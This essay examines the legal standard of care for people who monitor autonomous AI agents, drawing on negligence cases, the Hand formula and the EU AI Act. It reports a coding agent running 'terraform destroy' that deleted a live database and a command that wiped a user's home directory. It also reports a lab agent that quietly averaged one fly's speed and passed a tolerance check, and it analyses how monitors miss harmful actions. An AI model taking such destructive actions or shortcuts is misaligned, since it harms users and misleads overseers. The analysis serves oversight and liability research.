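# A Reasonable Standard of Vigilance for People Who Monitor Autonomous AI Agents

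## What a monitor of AI agents does, and what negligence law asks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages, editing files or moving money. The organisation that puts an agent to work, its deployer, usually assigns a person, the agent's monitor, to check those actions and stop the harmful ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as people deliberately watching a system's operation and output and stepping in when a risk calls for it. When a monitor misses a harmful action and somebody else bears the loss, one main route to compensation in common-law countries is a negligence claim. Such a claim depends on the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a person in a given position. Courts developed that standard in cases about barges, buggies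 and haystacks, and applying it to a person watching software requires looking closely at what that person can see.

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The move used Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" that records what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Partway through, as Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the agent reported that it could not finish that way and would run `terraform destroy` instead, which would be cleaner. This seemed logical to him, and he let it run.

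Grigorev had missed an earlier step. During the clean-up he had copied the old state file across, and the agent had unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's record now listed the live course platform. The command deleted the servers, the database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he added that he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the only check was his own chance to interrupt it. Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that some programmers choose such settings partly to save time.

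The two words `terraform destroy` read exactly the same whether the state file lists a few duplicates or a whole business.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Some monitors approve or refuse actions beforehand. The agent stops and shows a proposed action, usually a line of text with a short explanation, and the monitor needs the skill to work out what that line will do. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, published a command that had deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. It first lists three project folders that plausibly needed deleting, but its last two characters stand for the user's entire home directory. A monitor who knows the notation and reads to the end of the line can catch that. Reading the command alone would not have saved Grigorev's database, because the danger was in a file the command did not mention. Permission prompts can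 fail in the same way. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog that promotes the company's own protective software, describes a developer who lost his files in October 2025 with prompts switched on. The system did not detect how much the command would affect before he approved it.

The volume of decisions also makes monitoring difficult. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), programmers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably safe, as the company says, so the figure does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic responded by adding software that scores an agent's actions before a person sees them, then allows them, blocks them or passes them to a monitor. An action that reaches a monitor this way is a flagged action. The company still recommends that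 people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other monitors watch the agent live. It acts without waiting for approval, while the monitor follows its commands, results and revised plans as they appear and can stop it. Grigorev was in this position. A monitor here fails by doing nothing, and the agent's speed determines how much time there is to act. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic usage data in which new users, who approve each action, interrupt about 5% of turns, while experienced users, who let the agent run, interrupt about 9%. Approving less therefore does not necessarily mean supervising less. These rates do not show how many interruptions prevented harm.

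In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied people supervising agents in a computational biology laboratory and found that watching agents live was the hardest form of oversight. Displays tend to show whatever the software can easily produce, such as a scrolling log of the agent's exchanges with other programs. Such a log does little to help a person notice when the agent keeps a wrong result and builds on it.

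The remaining form of monitoring is review afterwards, when the monitor has the finished output and the full log. The reviewer is no longer under time pressure and can't prevent harm that has already happened, but can still repair it or stop it from happening again. Logs are long, however. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. Checking only the answer is quicker but can mislead. In the biology laboratory, an agent told to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies used the speed of just one. The result happened to fall within tolerance, so only reading the steps revealed the shortcut.

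Someone chooses which of these forms a monitor's work takes, and a court can judge that choice as conduct too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes a person who approves an agent's actions from one who merely observes them. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a designer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step.

### The elements of negligence

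Negligence is a civil wrong that requires no intention to harm. In a hypothetical variation on the February case, Grigorev is an employee of a hosting firm whose job that night is to watch the agent, and a client permanently loses its database. The client sues for negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists what such a claimant must prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link, and an injury.

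Establishing a duty of care is rarely the obstacle in a negligence claim. Choi writes that modern American courts tend to recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. The best-known exception is that a passer-by need not rescue a stranger. But a person can also take on a duty, and someone who accepts the job of stopping an agent's harmful actions seems very different from a passer-by.

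Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, an objective standard based on how a reasonable person would act in the same circumstances. In the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a landowner kept a haystack that was liable to catch fire close to his neighbour's cottages, and it did catch fire. The rule from the case, according to the University of Western Ontario's teaching note *Vaughan v. Menlove*, is that a person may be held to the standard even if they are incapable of meeting it. The judge said that a standard that varied with each defendant's abilities would be "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all". Choi's modern example is that the law holds a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver to the same standard. The law therefore makes no obvious allowance for a monitor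 who is new, or for one who meant to pay attention but drifted.

Common practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable, but it isn't decisive. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people are coming to rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Even if that became normal across the industry, it could still be unreasonable, because, as Choi explains, a whole industry can lag behind acceptable precautions. Courts do, however, measure doctors and lawyers against the established customs of their professions. Choi thinks a customary standard may suit AI developers while practices are still changing. It could work poorly for monitors, because a custom of approving nearly everything is easy to establish.

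Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable a consequence. In Martin v. Herzog (1920), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a car struck a buggy travelling at night without the lights that a statute required. New York's highest court held that driving unlit was negligent in itself, but counted against the driver only if it had contributed to the collision: "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do". Likewise, a monitor who approved a command without reading it has a defence if a careful reading would have revealed nothing. The hosting firm's client would have to show that a careful monitor would have done more than read the command, for instance by asking for a list of what `terraform destroy` would delete.

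The last requirement is damage. A monitor who sleeps through a shift in which nothing goes wrong may deserve to be fired but owes nobody compensation. Negligence claims typically involve bodily harm or property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, and leave them to contract law. Choi notes exceptions, including professional malpractice and some data breach cases. Many mistakes an agent can make, such as misdirecting a payment, fall close to the line between property damage and purely economic loss, so a claimant could prove carelessness and still need a contract to recover anything.

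### The Hand formula

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook, lists three main factors for deciding whether someone was careful enough: how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome precautions would be. The best-known way of combining these factors comes from a case about an absent watchman.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed it, and it sank. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat if anyone aboard had noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand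 of the federal appeals court in New York wrote the owner's duty as algebra. Call the probability of the accident P, the loss L and the burden of adequate precautions B. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand applied this with some restraint. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the court required a bargee aboard only during the working hours of daylight, and only in the conditions of that crowded wartime harbour. He also considered the collision and the sinking separately. The bargee's absence did not count against the barge's owner for the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest about the lines. But the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because the bargee was absent.

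In practice, the Hand test is applied to each added precaution. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, imagines a railway whose sparks have a 50% chance each year of causing a $200,000 crop fire, an expected loss of $100,000. Spark arresters cost $35,000 a year and cut the chance to 30%, which averts $40,000 in expected loss, so omitting them is negligent. Electrifying the line would cost $200,000 a year and avert the full $100,000, so the railway need not do it. Replacing the arresters with electrification would not be justified either, because it would cost $165,000 more a year and avert only another $60,000. For monitoring, the added precaution might be another minute spent on an action, another person on the shift, or another class of action that needs approval. After an accident, a little more attention would nearly always have helped, but under the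 Hand test its omission was negligent only if the expected benefit beforehand outweighed the cost, including the work the agents lose while they wait.

Grigorev's account contains an unusually clear example. The agent had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, which is less than vigilant monitoring would cost. If losing the platform would have cost $50,000, separation at $120 a year is worth paying for when it lowers the annual chance of that loss by just 0.25 percentage points.

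The formula has critics, including Weil in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Pandya himself points out that judges do not typically instruct juries in it and that the quantities are hard to estimate, a difficulty Hand acknowledged. A deployer is better placed to estimate them than a barge owner, because it can log and count every action its agents take.

### Whose conduct a court can judge

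In *Carroll Towing*, the bargee's employer paid, not the bargee. When an AI agent causes harm, three parties could be liable. The monitor is responsible for the attention they give to the action on the screen. The deployer decides how many monitors there are, how long they work, what they must approve and what the agent can access. The developer, the organisation that builds the agent or the software around it, decides what a prompt displays and whether the stop button works in time. Passi and Singh divide the duties similarly, with builders responsible for making an agent's work inspectable and deployers for providing time, training and authority.

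Employers share liability for what their employees do negligently in the course of the job, as Choi explains, so a claim about a monitor's inattention will often extend to the deployer. The deployer's own choices can also be negligent. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A standard that applied only to the monitor's conduct would encourage both problems.

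### An example in numbers

Suppose a company's agents perform 40,000 actions a day, 4 of which are seriously harmful. Six monitors each spend five hours a day reviewing actions, and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing every action would take 2,000 hours a day, but the monitors have 30 hours between them.

So an automated check has to choose what they see, and two figures describe how well it chooses. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions stopped; for the check, holding an action until a monitor decides counts as stopping it. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions flagged. Suppose that on one day the check produces these results, also assumed:

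| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a monitor | 3 | 400 |
| Let through | 1 | 39,596 |
| Total | 4 | 39,996 |
| Resulting rate | Catch rate: 75% | False alarm rate: 1% |

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one in a hundred of the actions that reach the monitors is harmful. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a check that let everything through would be right 99.99% of the time and catch nothing. The monitors' catch rate also differs from the company's. If the monitors refuse two of the three harmful actions they are shown, they catch 67%, but the company has stopped only two out of four, or 50%, because the fourth never reached them. Monitors may in fact catch less than 67%. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of the same ones.

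Anyone writing a standard of care for these six people must first decide whether a monitor can just read a flagged command or must also look up what it will affect. The answer depends on the load, because reviewing 403 actions at three minutes each is a different job from reviewing a thousand at the same pace. The deployer mostly decides which of the 40,000 actions should reach a person, and no monitor had a chance to catch the one harmful action that the check let through. When a monitor misses a harmful action after approving hundreds of harmless ones that week, someone also has to be able to show whether the monitor was paying attention.

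## How courts judge a lapse of attention

A monitor who intends to read every flagged action will eventually approve one without paying attention to it. This is a lapse, an unintended failure to take a precaution, and everyone who does repetitive work has them. Grady's *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994) cites an estimate that drivers make 20 decisions a mile and one error every two miles, or one in 40 decisions. Almost all of these errors are harmless, since the same estimate puts collisions at one per 61,000 miles. Courts see only the drivers who collide, and must decide whether the kind of error every driver makes was negligent in that case.

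### Quality, rate and compliance

Grady, a law professor, uses the example of an airliner's cargo door to discuss both the quality of a precaution and how often it must be taken. Courts can settle both questions with the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the loss it is expected to prevent. The airline needs a better latch only if the improvement would be worth its cost. Likewise, if a second inspection before take-off would cost more than it is likely to save, the airline is required to inspect the door once per take-off.

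The compliance rate is the share of due inspections that the inspector makes. Over a career, even a conscientious inspector will forget one or two. Grady claims that courts typically expect a compliance rate of 100% and treat each shortfall, which he calls a compliance error, as negligence without weighing costs.

Applying the Hand formula to that one door would not clear the inspector of negligence, because looking at it would have taken a minute and the possible loss was an aircraft. But this calculation leaves out the effort of being consistent. Grady argues that never forgetting takes more effort than all the individual inspections added together. He compares it to tennis, where a champion who tried to eliminate unforced errors would have to play so cautiously that she would lose. Reasonable people therefore accept some low rate of lapses. A court that calls one of those lapses negligence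 is actually imposing strict liability, or liability without fault.

Mackey v. Allen, a 1965 Kentucky case, involved both kinds of failure. A building had one outside door to a medical clinic and another to a dark basement. A woman looking for the clinic opened the wrong door and fell down the steps. The court held the clinic liable for not putting up a warning sign even though another woman had made the same mistake weeks earlier. It also held a pharmacist liable for letting a delivery person into the basement and forgetting to lock the door afterwards. A sign only has to be put up once, and a court can compare its cost with the falls it would prevent, whereas the pharmacist had to remember the lock every time. Nobody in the case raised the fact that he had been busy filling prescriptions.

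For a monitor of AI agents, the quality of the precaution depends on what a review includes, such as looking up what a command will affect. The required rate depends on which actions need review. The deployer usually decides both, and a claimant who challenges those decisions has to argue about costs. Compliance depends on whether the monitor properly reviewed the action in dispute.

### The brakeman and the lawyer

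Grady contrasts two cases. In Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co. (1931), an employee had to brake every roller coaster car at a curve. Once, for an unexplained reason, he missed, and the car left the track. The federal appeals court called the missed braking "clear negligence itself" and upheld the judgment against the company, regardless of how many cars he had braked correctly.

In Myers v. Beem, a 1985 Colorado case, a lawyer visited an injured man in hospital and agreed to sue the hospital for him. The lawyer forgot to file the claim before the time limit passed. He admitted that he had "screwed up", and at the malpractice trial he testified that he had made a mistake. The jury found in his favour anyway, and the appeals court let the verdict stand because the law does not require a lawyer to be infallible.

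In 1994 Grady thought that the roller-coaster rule was the usual one, though he described his evidence as modest. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) complicates this with many cases in which American appeals courts let juries forgive plain lapses, including those of surgeons who left sponges in patients and pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug. One jury forgave a teacher who lost her grip on a piñata bat and hit a pupil, after witnesses had vouched for her concern for safety. In Minnegren v. Nozar (2016), two independent witnesses said that a driver had run a stop sign. The driver testified that he had stopped and looked, and also told the jury that he was "only human". He won, and the injured woman had to pay his court costs. The appeals court had to take the facts in his favour, so the case is a less clear example of a forgiven lapse.

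Other juries have found defendants liable on very similar facts, and the appeals courts let those verdicts stand too. The 1994 claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. A lapse will normally get a lawsuit to an American jury and will support a verdict against the person who lapsed, but it does not guarantee one. Grady calls the result a "stochastic tax", meaning that liability falls at random on people who make the same mistakes.

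Courts do not always let a jury excuse neglect. When a pilot crashed after going several hours without checking his fuel gauge, the court found him negligent without leaving the question to the jury, because it regarded his neglect as deliberate. A monitor who approves the rest of the queue without reading it, just to go home, is also neglecting the job deliberately rather than having a lapse of attention.

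### Excuses that courts accept

Courts have long accepted a sudden emergency as an excuse. A person who faces immediate danger, with no time to weigh the options, is not negligent merely because another choice would have turned out better. Gregson's *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person* traces the English version to an 1879 judgment about a shipping collision, in which a crew turned the wrong way moments before impact. The judges said nobody should expect "perfect presence of mind" in such a moment. English courts have since excused a jockey who took a corner too fast and a police driver who skidded into a suspect's car.

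American courts refuse the emergency excuse to anyone whose own negligence caused the emergency. A monitor who is watching an agent live and has four seconds to stop a deletion could plausibly use the excuse after pressing the wrong button. It would be much less convincing from someone who had switched off the permission prompts, as Grigorev had before his agent deleted the course platform, because that choice left only seconds to react.

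Courts also recognise momentary distraction, but mostly as an excuse for victims. If a shop's display draws a customer's eye away from a hole in the floor, the shop can't easily blame the customer for not looking down. Defendants rarely get the same allowance. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, treat Plowman v. Digatono, a 1995 Minnesota case, as an exception. A police officer looked away from the road to hang up his radio microphone and ran into the car ahead. The jury found him not negligent, and the appeals court agreed that a jury could reach that verdict. The case would be the nearest precedent for a monitor who missed a harmful action while answering a message the job required them to answer.

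English judges have drawn a similar distinction between victims and defendants. In Caswell v Powell Duffryn (1940), machinery that a mining company had failed to fence killed a miner, and the company argued that he had been careless. Lord Wright replied that courts must allow for long hours, fatigue, noise and the slackening of attention that comes with repetitive work. These conditions closely resemble a monitor's, but Lord Wright was discussing the victim's fault, not the defendant's. In Jones v Staveley Iron (1955–56), a crane driver lifted a load without first testing that it was secure, and it trapped the hand of a worker who had failed to warn her that it was off-centre. The trial judge excused them both, but the higher courts excused only the injured man. Gregson notes that later judges have largely forgotten this decision and now often excuse defendants as well.

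The broadest excuse is an error of judgment. Gregson describes an auction valuer who priced two oil paintings at £30 to £50. They sold for £840, then resold for more than £88,000 after someone suggested that they were by George Stubbs. The valuer was not negligent, because competent valuers can disagree. However, the House of Lords has warned that calling a mistake an error of judgment does not determine whether it was negligent, since a reasonable professional would make some such errors and not others.

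Cooter and Porat find that courts excuse faulty judgment more readily than faulty execution. In Powell v. Kleinman (2007), a California patient sued his doctors over a spinal injury. The court held that the doctors could be liable for failing to carry out a scan they had decided on, and for assuming without asking that the hospital had done another test, but not for deciding that certain tests were unnecessary. Cooter and Porat also sorted 191,082 American malpractice claims from 1991 to 2005 and classified roughly 80% as faulty execution. This is weaker support, because the number of claims does not show how many succeeded and because, as they acknowledge, bad decisions are harder to prove than botched procedures.

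In the hypothetical hosting firm case, a monitor might list what `terraform destroy` would delete, study the list and wrongly conclude that it contains only duplicates. They could argue that this was an error of judgment. A monitor who meant to open the list but didn't would have made an error of execution. The agent's log would show the same approval in both cases, so a monitor who wants the more forgiving treatment given to errors of judgment needs a record showing that they studied the list and what they concluded.

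### Care taken before the lapse

Cooter and Porat separate the care a person takes at the critical moment from the steps that make a lapse at that moment less likely. They imagine a motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles without cruise control. The speed limit is 70 miles per hour, so he aims for 65, but nobody can hold a speed exactly. Near the end of the trip his attention drifts, he reaches 73, and he has an accident he would have avoided at 70.

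Keeping to a reasonable speed is what they call first-order precaution, because it directly affects the chance of an accident. Checking the speedometer, stopping to rest, sleeping well the night before and choosing 65 as the target are second-order precautions. A plainer name for these is preparatory care. If x₁ is the care a person achieves at the moment in question, x₁* the level the law requires, and x₂ their preparatory care, then

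probability of a lapse = P(x₁ < x₁* | x₂)

The motorist chooses his level of preparatory care, x₂, but not his level of care at each moment, x₁, which varies slightly from minute to minute. More preparatory care can raise his average level of care, as aiming for a lower speed does, or make his care more consistent, as checking the speedometer does. In both cases his care falls below the legal standard less often, but it still does sometimes.

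For a monitor, x₁ is the attention they give to one flagged action. Preparatory care includes sleep, training, breaks and a limit on how many actions they review, and the deployer controls much of it. Under the ordinary rule, preparatory care is not a defence, so the motorist is liable at 73 however well he slept. Cooter and Porat would change this for some activities. But poor preparation can be negligent even where the conduct at the critical moment was reasonable. In Cooter and Porat's example, a driver reasonably swerves to avoid a child but hits another car because he had neglected his brakes. Similarly, a claimant who cannot show that a monitor's last-second decision was careless might still show that the deployer had kept the monitor at the screen for eleven hours.

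### One moment or a year of reviews

In the running example, six monitors review the actions that an automated check flags. Suppose that over a year the check flags an average of 420 actions a day, slightly more than on the day described earlier, and that an average of 3.6 of them are harmful. Each monitor then reviews an average of 70 actions a day, 0.6 of them harmful, which adds up to 15,400 reviews over 220 working days. A monitor who takes proper care in 99.9% of them still has about 15 lapses a year.

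Nearly all of these lapses occur during harmless actions and go unnoticed. A claim can arise only from a lapse on one of the 132 harmful actions the monitor sees in a year. The table compares a monitor assumed to catch 99.9% of those harmful actions with one assumed to catch 60%.

| | 99.9% catch rate | 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions one monitor sees in a year | 132 | 132 |
| Misses in a year, one monitor | 0.13 | 53 |
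| Misses in a year, all six monitors | 0.8 | 317 |

The better monitor misses a harmful action about once every seven or eight years, but a company with six such monitors should expect a miss roughly every 15 months. Real monitors are unlikely to be that good, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far less than 60%. Not all of the 53 misses are lapses, because they include actions that the monitor read with full attention and misjudged.

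In *Accidents and Aggregates*, Fennell asks how much of a person's conduct a court should examine. Some people lapse rarely and others constantly, and which lapses cause accidents is a matter of luck. Courts examine only the lapse that did the harm, so in principle they treat someone who rarely lapses but causes an accident the same as someone who lapses constantly and causes one. Someone who lapses constantly but happens to cause no accident pays no damages.

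A single miss can still be evidence of a habitual problem. If half of a large staff caught 99.9% of harmful actions and half caught 60%, the weaker half would be responsible for 400 of every 401 misses. A court that knew only of one miss would nearly always be right to suspect a habitual problem. But if the work is so hard or the load so heavy that nobody does better than 60%, a court can infer nothing about the particular monitor from a miss. To draw the inference, a court needs separate evidence of what a careful person could have achieved in that job.

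American courts rarely consider a person's past record when deciding liability, though letting them see the monitor's record would be the obvious remedy. They exclude a surgeon's or pharmacist's earlier mistakes. Grady suggests that judges fear being misled by a small, unlucky sample, because a surgeon who has left two sponges behind may still have a better record than most. Courts are more willing to admit earlier accidents that point to a dangerous condition, such as previous falls over the same concrete divider in a car park. Ten misses by different monitors using the same confusing screen are more like those falls than like a surgeon's mistakes, so a claimant might get them admitted against the deployer.

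Courts tend to judge machines by their overall record. Fennell compares a surgeon who leaves a sponge behind once in a million operations with a sponge-counting machine that fails equally often. A court asks whether the surgeon could have counted again, and she could have. For the machine, it asks whether a more accurate one would have been worth the money. The company in the running example would therefore probably defend its automated check, which lets through some harmful actions every week, by citing its error rate, while the monitor would have to defend a single click.

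Fennell's explanation is that a machine's errors come with a visible record of everything it got right, while most human conduct goes unrecorded. Monitors are unusual because the software can log every decision they make and how long it took. The log would show that a monitor approved 60 actions in a minute, but not whether someone who kept an action open for three minutes was reading it.

### Whether to demand perfection

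There is a strong argument that courts should keep holding people liable for unavoidable lapses. The client whose database disappears did nothing wrong, and somebody has to bear the loss. Since Vaughan v. Menlove, a case about a haystack fire, courts have been willing to hold people to a standard they personally cannot meet, so an unavoidable lapse is not obviously a reason to deny the victim compensation.

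Courts would also find it hard to forgive only reasonable lapses, because an unavoidable lapse looks the same as an avoidable one. A driver can always say she was watching the road carefully until just before the accident, and the pedestrian has no way to rebut this. Grady thinks a court trying to tell the two kinds of lapse apart would end up judging the defendant's character, with friends and colleagues testifying to how careful she normally is.

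Fennell adds that liability for lapses makes people pay for the extra risk they create by doing more of an activity. Someone who drives twice as far will have about twice as many lapses. If courts excused lapses, a careful driver could double her mileage without increasing her expected liability. The same applies to a deployer that doubles the number of actions its agents take. An insurer can turn the rare, large awards into a regular premium, which makes the randomness of liability easier to bear.

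However, liability for unavoidable lapses turns defendants into insurers of their victims, and Grady points out that people can often buy insurance more cheaply than they can sue. Gregson objects that the law compares the defendant with a reasonable person, and a person is fallible. He quotes an anaesthetist's remark that giving a patient the wrong drug is not reasonable, but that reasonable doctors do it. If every such error were negligent, the law would be holding people to the standard of a computer. Gregson rejects the Hand formula as a complete test of negligence because a person can fail it and still have behaved as reasonable people do.

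The case for requiring perfect compliance is much stronger for a deployer than for a monitor, because a deployer chooses how many actions its agents take and can insure against lapses. An employee who monitors the agents has to review whatever arrives in the queue, and no amount of liability will make her attention perfect.

### Which precedent fits a monitor

Repetition counts against the monitor. Grady observed in 1994 that courts rarely consider excuses from people who fail in a duty they must perform repeatedly, and making 15,400 reviews a year is more like braking roller-coaster cars than practising law. Myers is also an awkward case for a monitor to rely on. The jury excused a lawyer who forgot a deadline, which is about as mechanical as forgetting a brake and involves no difficult professional judgment.

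Grady's later article draws a more useful distinction between repeated precautions that are the same every time, like counting sponges, and those that vary with the risk, like deciding how thoroughly to repair a dangerous machine. Courts use cost-benefit reasoning to stop juries from demanding too much of the variable kind, but they almost never do so for the uniform kind. A monitor's job includes both. If the procedure requires opening the list of affected resources before approving any deletion, that step is the same every time, and a monitor who skips it is in the brakeman's position. Deciding whether a payment to an unfamiliar supplier looks suspicious takes judgment, and how long to spend on it depends on the amount and the circumstances.

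Security guards may be a closer comparison to monitors than the brakeman or the lawyer, because they too look for a rare dangerous case among many harmless ones. In Yearwood v. Club Miami (2012), guards and police officers at a Georgia nightclub patted down every customer in two stages but missed a weapon, which a customer then used to attack the claimant. The court ruled for the club without a trial and stressed how elaborate its precautions were. Grady takes the decision to suggest that a defendant with a costly safety plan should not be liable for every lapse in it, since that would punish investment in safety. A deployer with a well-staffed review system would certainly cite this case, but it is less useful to one whose six monitors have three minutes to review an action that takes ten to understand.

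The choice of precedent affects what a claimant has to prove. A claimant suing a brakeman only has to show that he missed the car, while one suing a professional usually needs an expert witness to explain what a competent member of the profession would have done, and can lose before trial without one. But a monitor who succeeds in being treated like a lawyer may face claims for lost profits that a brakeman would not, because malpractice is one of the exceptions to the rule against recovering purely economic loss.

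### Where no settled practice exists

An expert can describe a professional standard only if one exists, and older occupations have customs that courts can examine. In *Crafter v. Metropolitan Railway* (1866), a passenger slipped on worn brass stair edges at King's Cross, on a staircase that 43,000 people used each month. The judges ruled against him partly because brass was the usual material on public stairs. In *Clapp v. Young* (1843), an American court held a schooner liable after it broke loose with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships empty was the custom in that harbour. Learned Hand cited that case when he held the absent bargee's employer partly responsible in *Carroll Towing*.

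Even doctors cannot always rely on custom. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found an ophthalmologist negligent for not giving a patient a glaucoma test, although doctors did not customarily test people under 40. Fennell notes that courts seldom question a professional's choice between accepted procedures but are much more willing to examine mistakes made while carrying one out.

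There is no comparable body of accepted procedure for monitoring AI agents. Programmers habitually approve nearly every permission prompt, but it would be a mistake to treat that habit as a professional standard. Without a custom to rely on, a court would have to weigh the risk against the burden of more careful review. It would probably also look at the deployer's own written rules, which are good evidence of what the deployer thought necessary but are not conclusive. In a 2004 Vermont case, a jury was free to excuse a supermarket that had left out the anti-slip floor runners its own safety standards required.

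Novelty can be a defence for a while. In Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks (1856), hydrants failed in an exceptional frost and flooded a house. The system was so new that the company had not realised someone needed to clear ice from the plugs, and the court found no negligence. A company facing a similar claim later would have had more trouble with that argument. Now that Grigorev has published his account, a professional monitor who approves `terraform destroy` without checking the state file will find it difficult to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

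## What statutes and regulators require of human overseers

A court that finds no settled practice for monitoring AI agents can still look for a written rule. Legislators have begun to write some, and the most detailed is the European Union's AI Act. Such rules are best treated as the minimum that the standard of care requires. A defendant who violates them may be unable to rebut a charge of carelessness, but compliance does not rule out negligence.

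### How a statute counts in a negligence claim

American courts generally treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself (negligence per se), as New York's highest court did in Martin v. Herzog, where someone drove a buggy without lights. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also requires that the statute be designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and that the victim belong to the group it protects. An English court reasoned similarly in Gorris v Scott (1874), after the sea washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens a statute required. The sheep's owner lost because Parliament had required pens to stop disease spreading between animals, not to keep them on board.

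A statute is most useful for defining reasonable care when the duty it imposes is concrete, such as a requirement that buggies have lights. If it requires only that oversight be "effective", a judge still has to decide what would have been effective, which is nearly the same as deciding what would have been reasonable.

Legal systems differ in how they treat a breach of statute when an injured person seeks compensation. English courts allow a separate claim for the breach only where Parliament intended one, though a breach can also be evidence of negligence. Germany's civil code makes a person liable for breaking a law meant to protect the victim. The EU's AI Act does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages, so national courts will have to decide how much weight to give a breach of it.

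Complying with a statute or regulation is weaker evidence than violating one. Under the Restatement, compliance suggests that the defendant was careful, but a court can still find that the situation called for more care. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may well be negligent. Likewise, a deployer that meets every written requirement for its monitors could still be negligent if it sends each of them a thousand flagged actions a day.

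### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, credit, education and the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The duties would apply to a company whose agents rank job applicants, but probably not to a small firm whose agent tidies up its web servers, as Grigorev's was doing when it deleted his database.

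Article 14 is about design, and its duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the developer must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
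- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

Some of these requirements are quite demanding. A prompt that shows only the words `terraform destroy` would hardly help a monitor interpret the output correctly. Bringing an agent to a halt in a safe state also requires more than a working stop button. Grigorev stopped his agent at first, but not in a safe state, and he lost the database during the clean-up.

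The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system in operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

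### A capability without a number

These articles describe what a monitor must be able to do. They do not limit the review load or set a required catch rate or a minimum time per review. American rules, by contrast, cap the daily workload of technicians who screen cervical smears. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they largely decide how many monitors to use.

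Article 14 sets a minimum number of human checkers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. If each would miss 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 16%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher. National or EU law can also waive the second check for police, border and asylum work on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

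Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls Article 14 of the EU AI Act a capability standard and argues that regulators cannot easily verify it, because they can see that a company assigned and trained someone but not whether that person could really have overturned a bad decision. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the subject, but the point seems right. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that in practice companies asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

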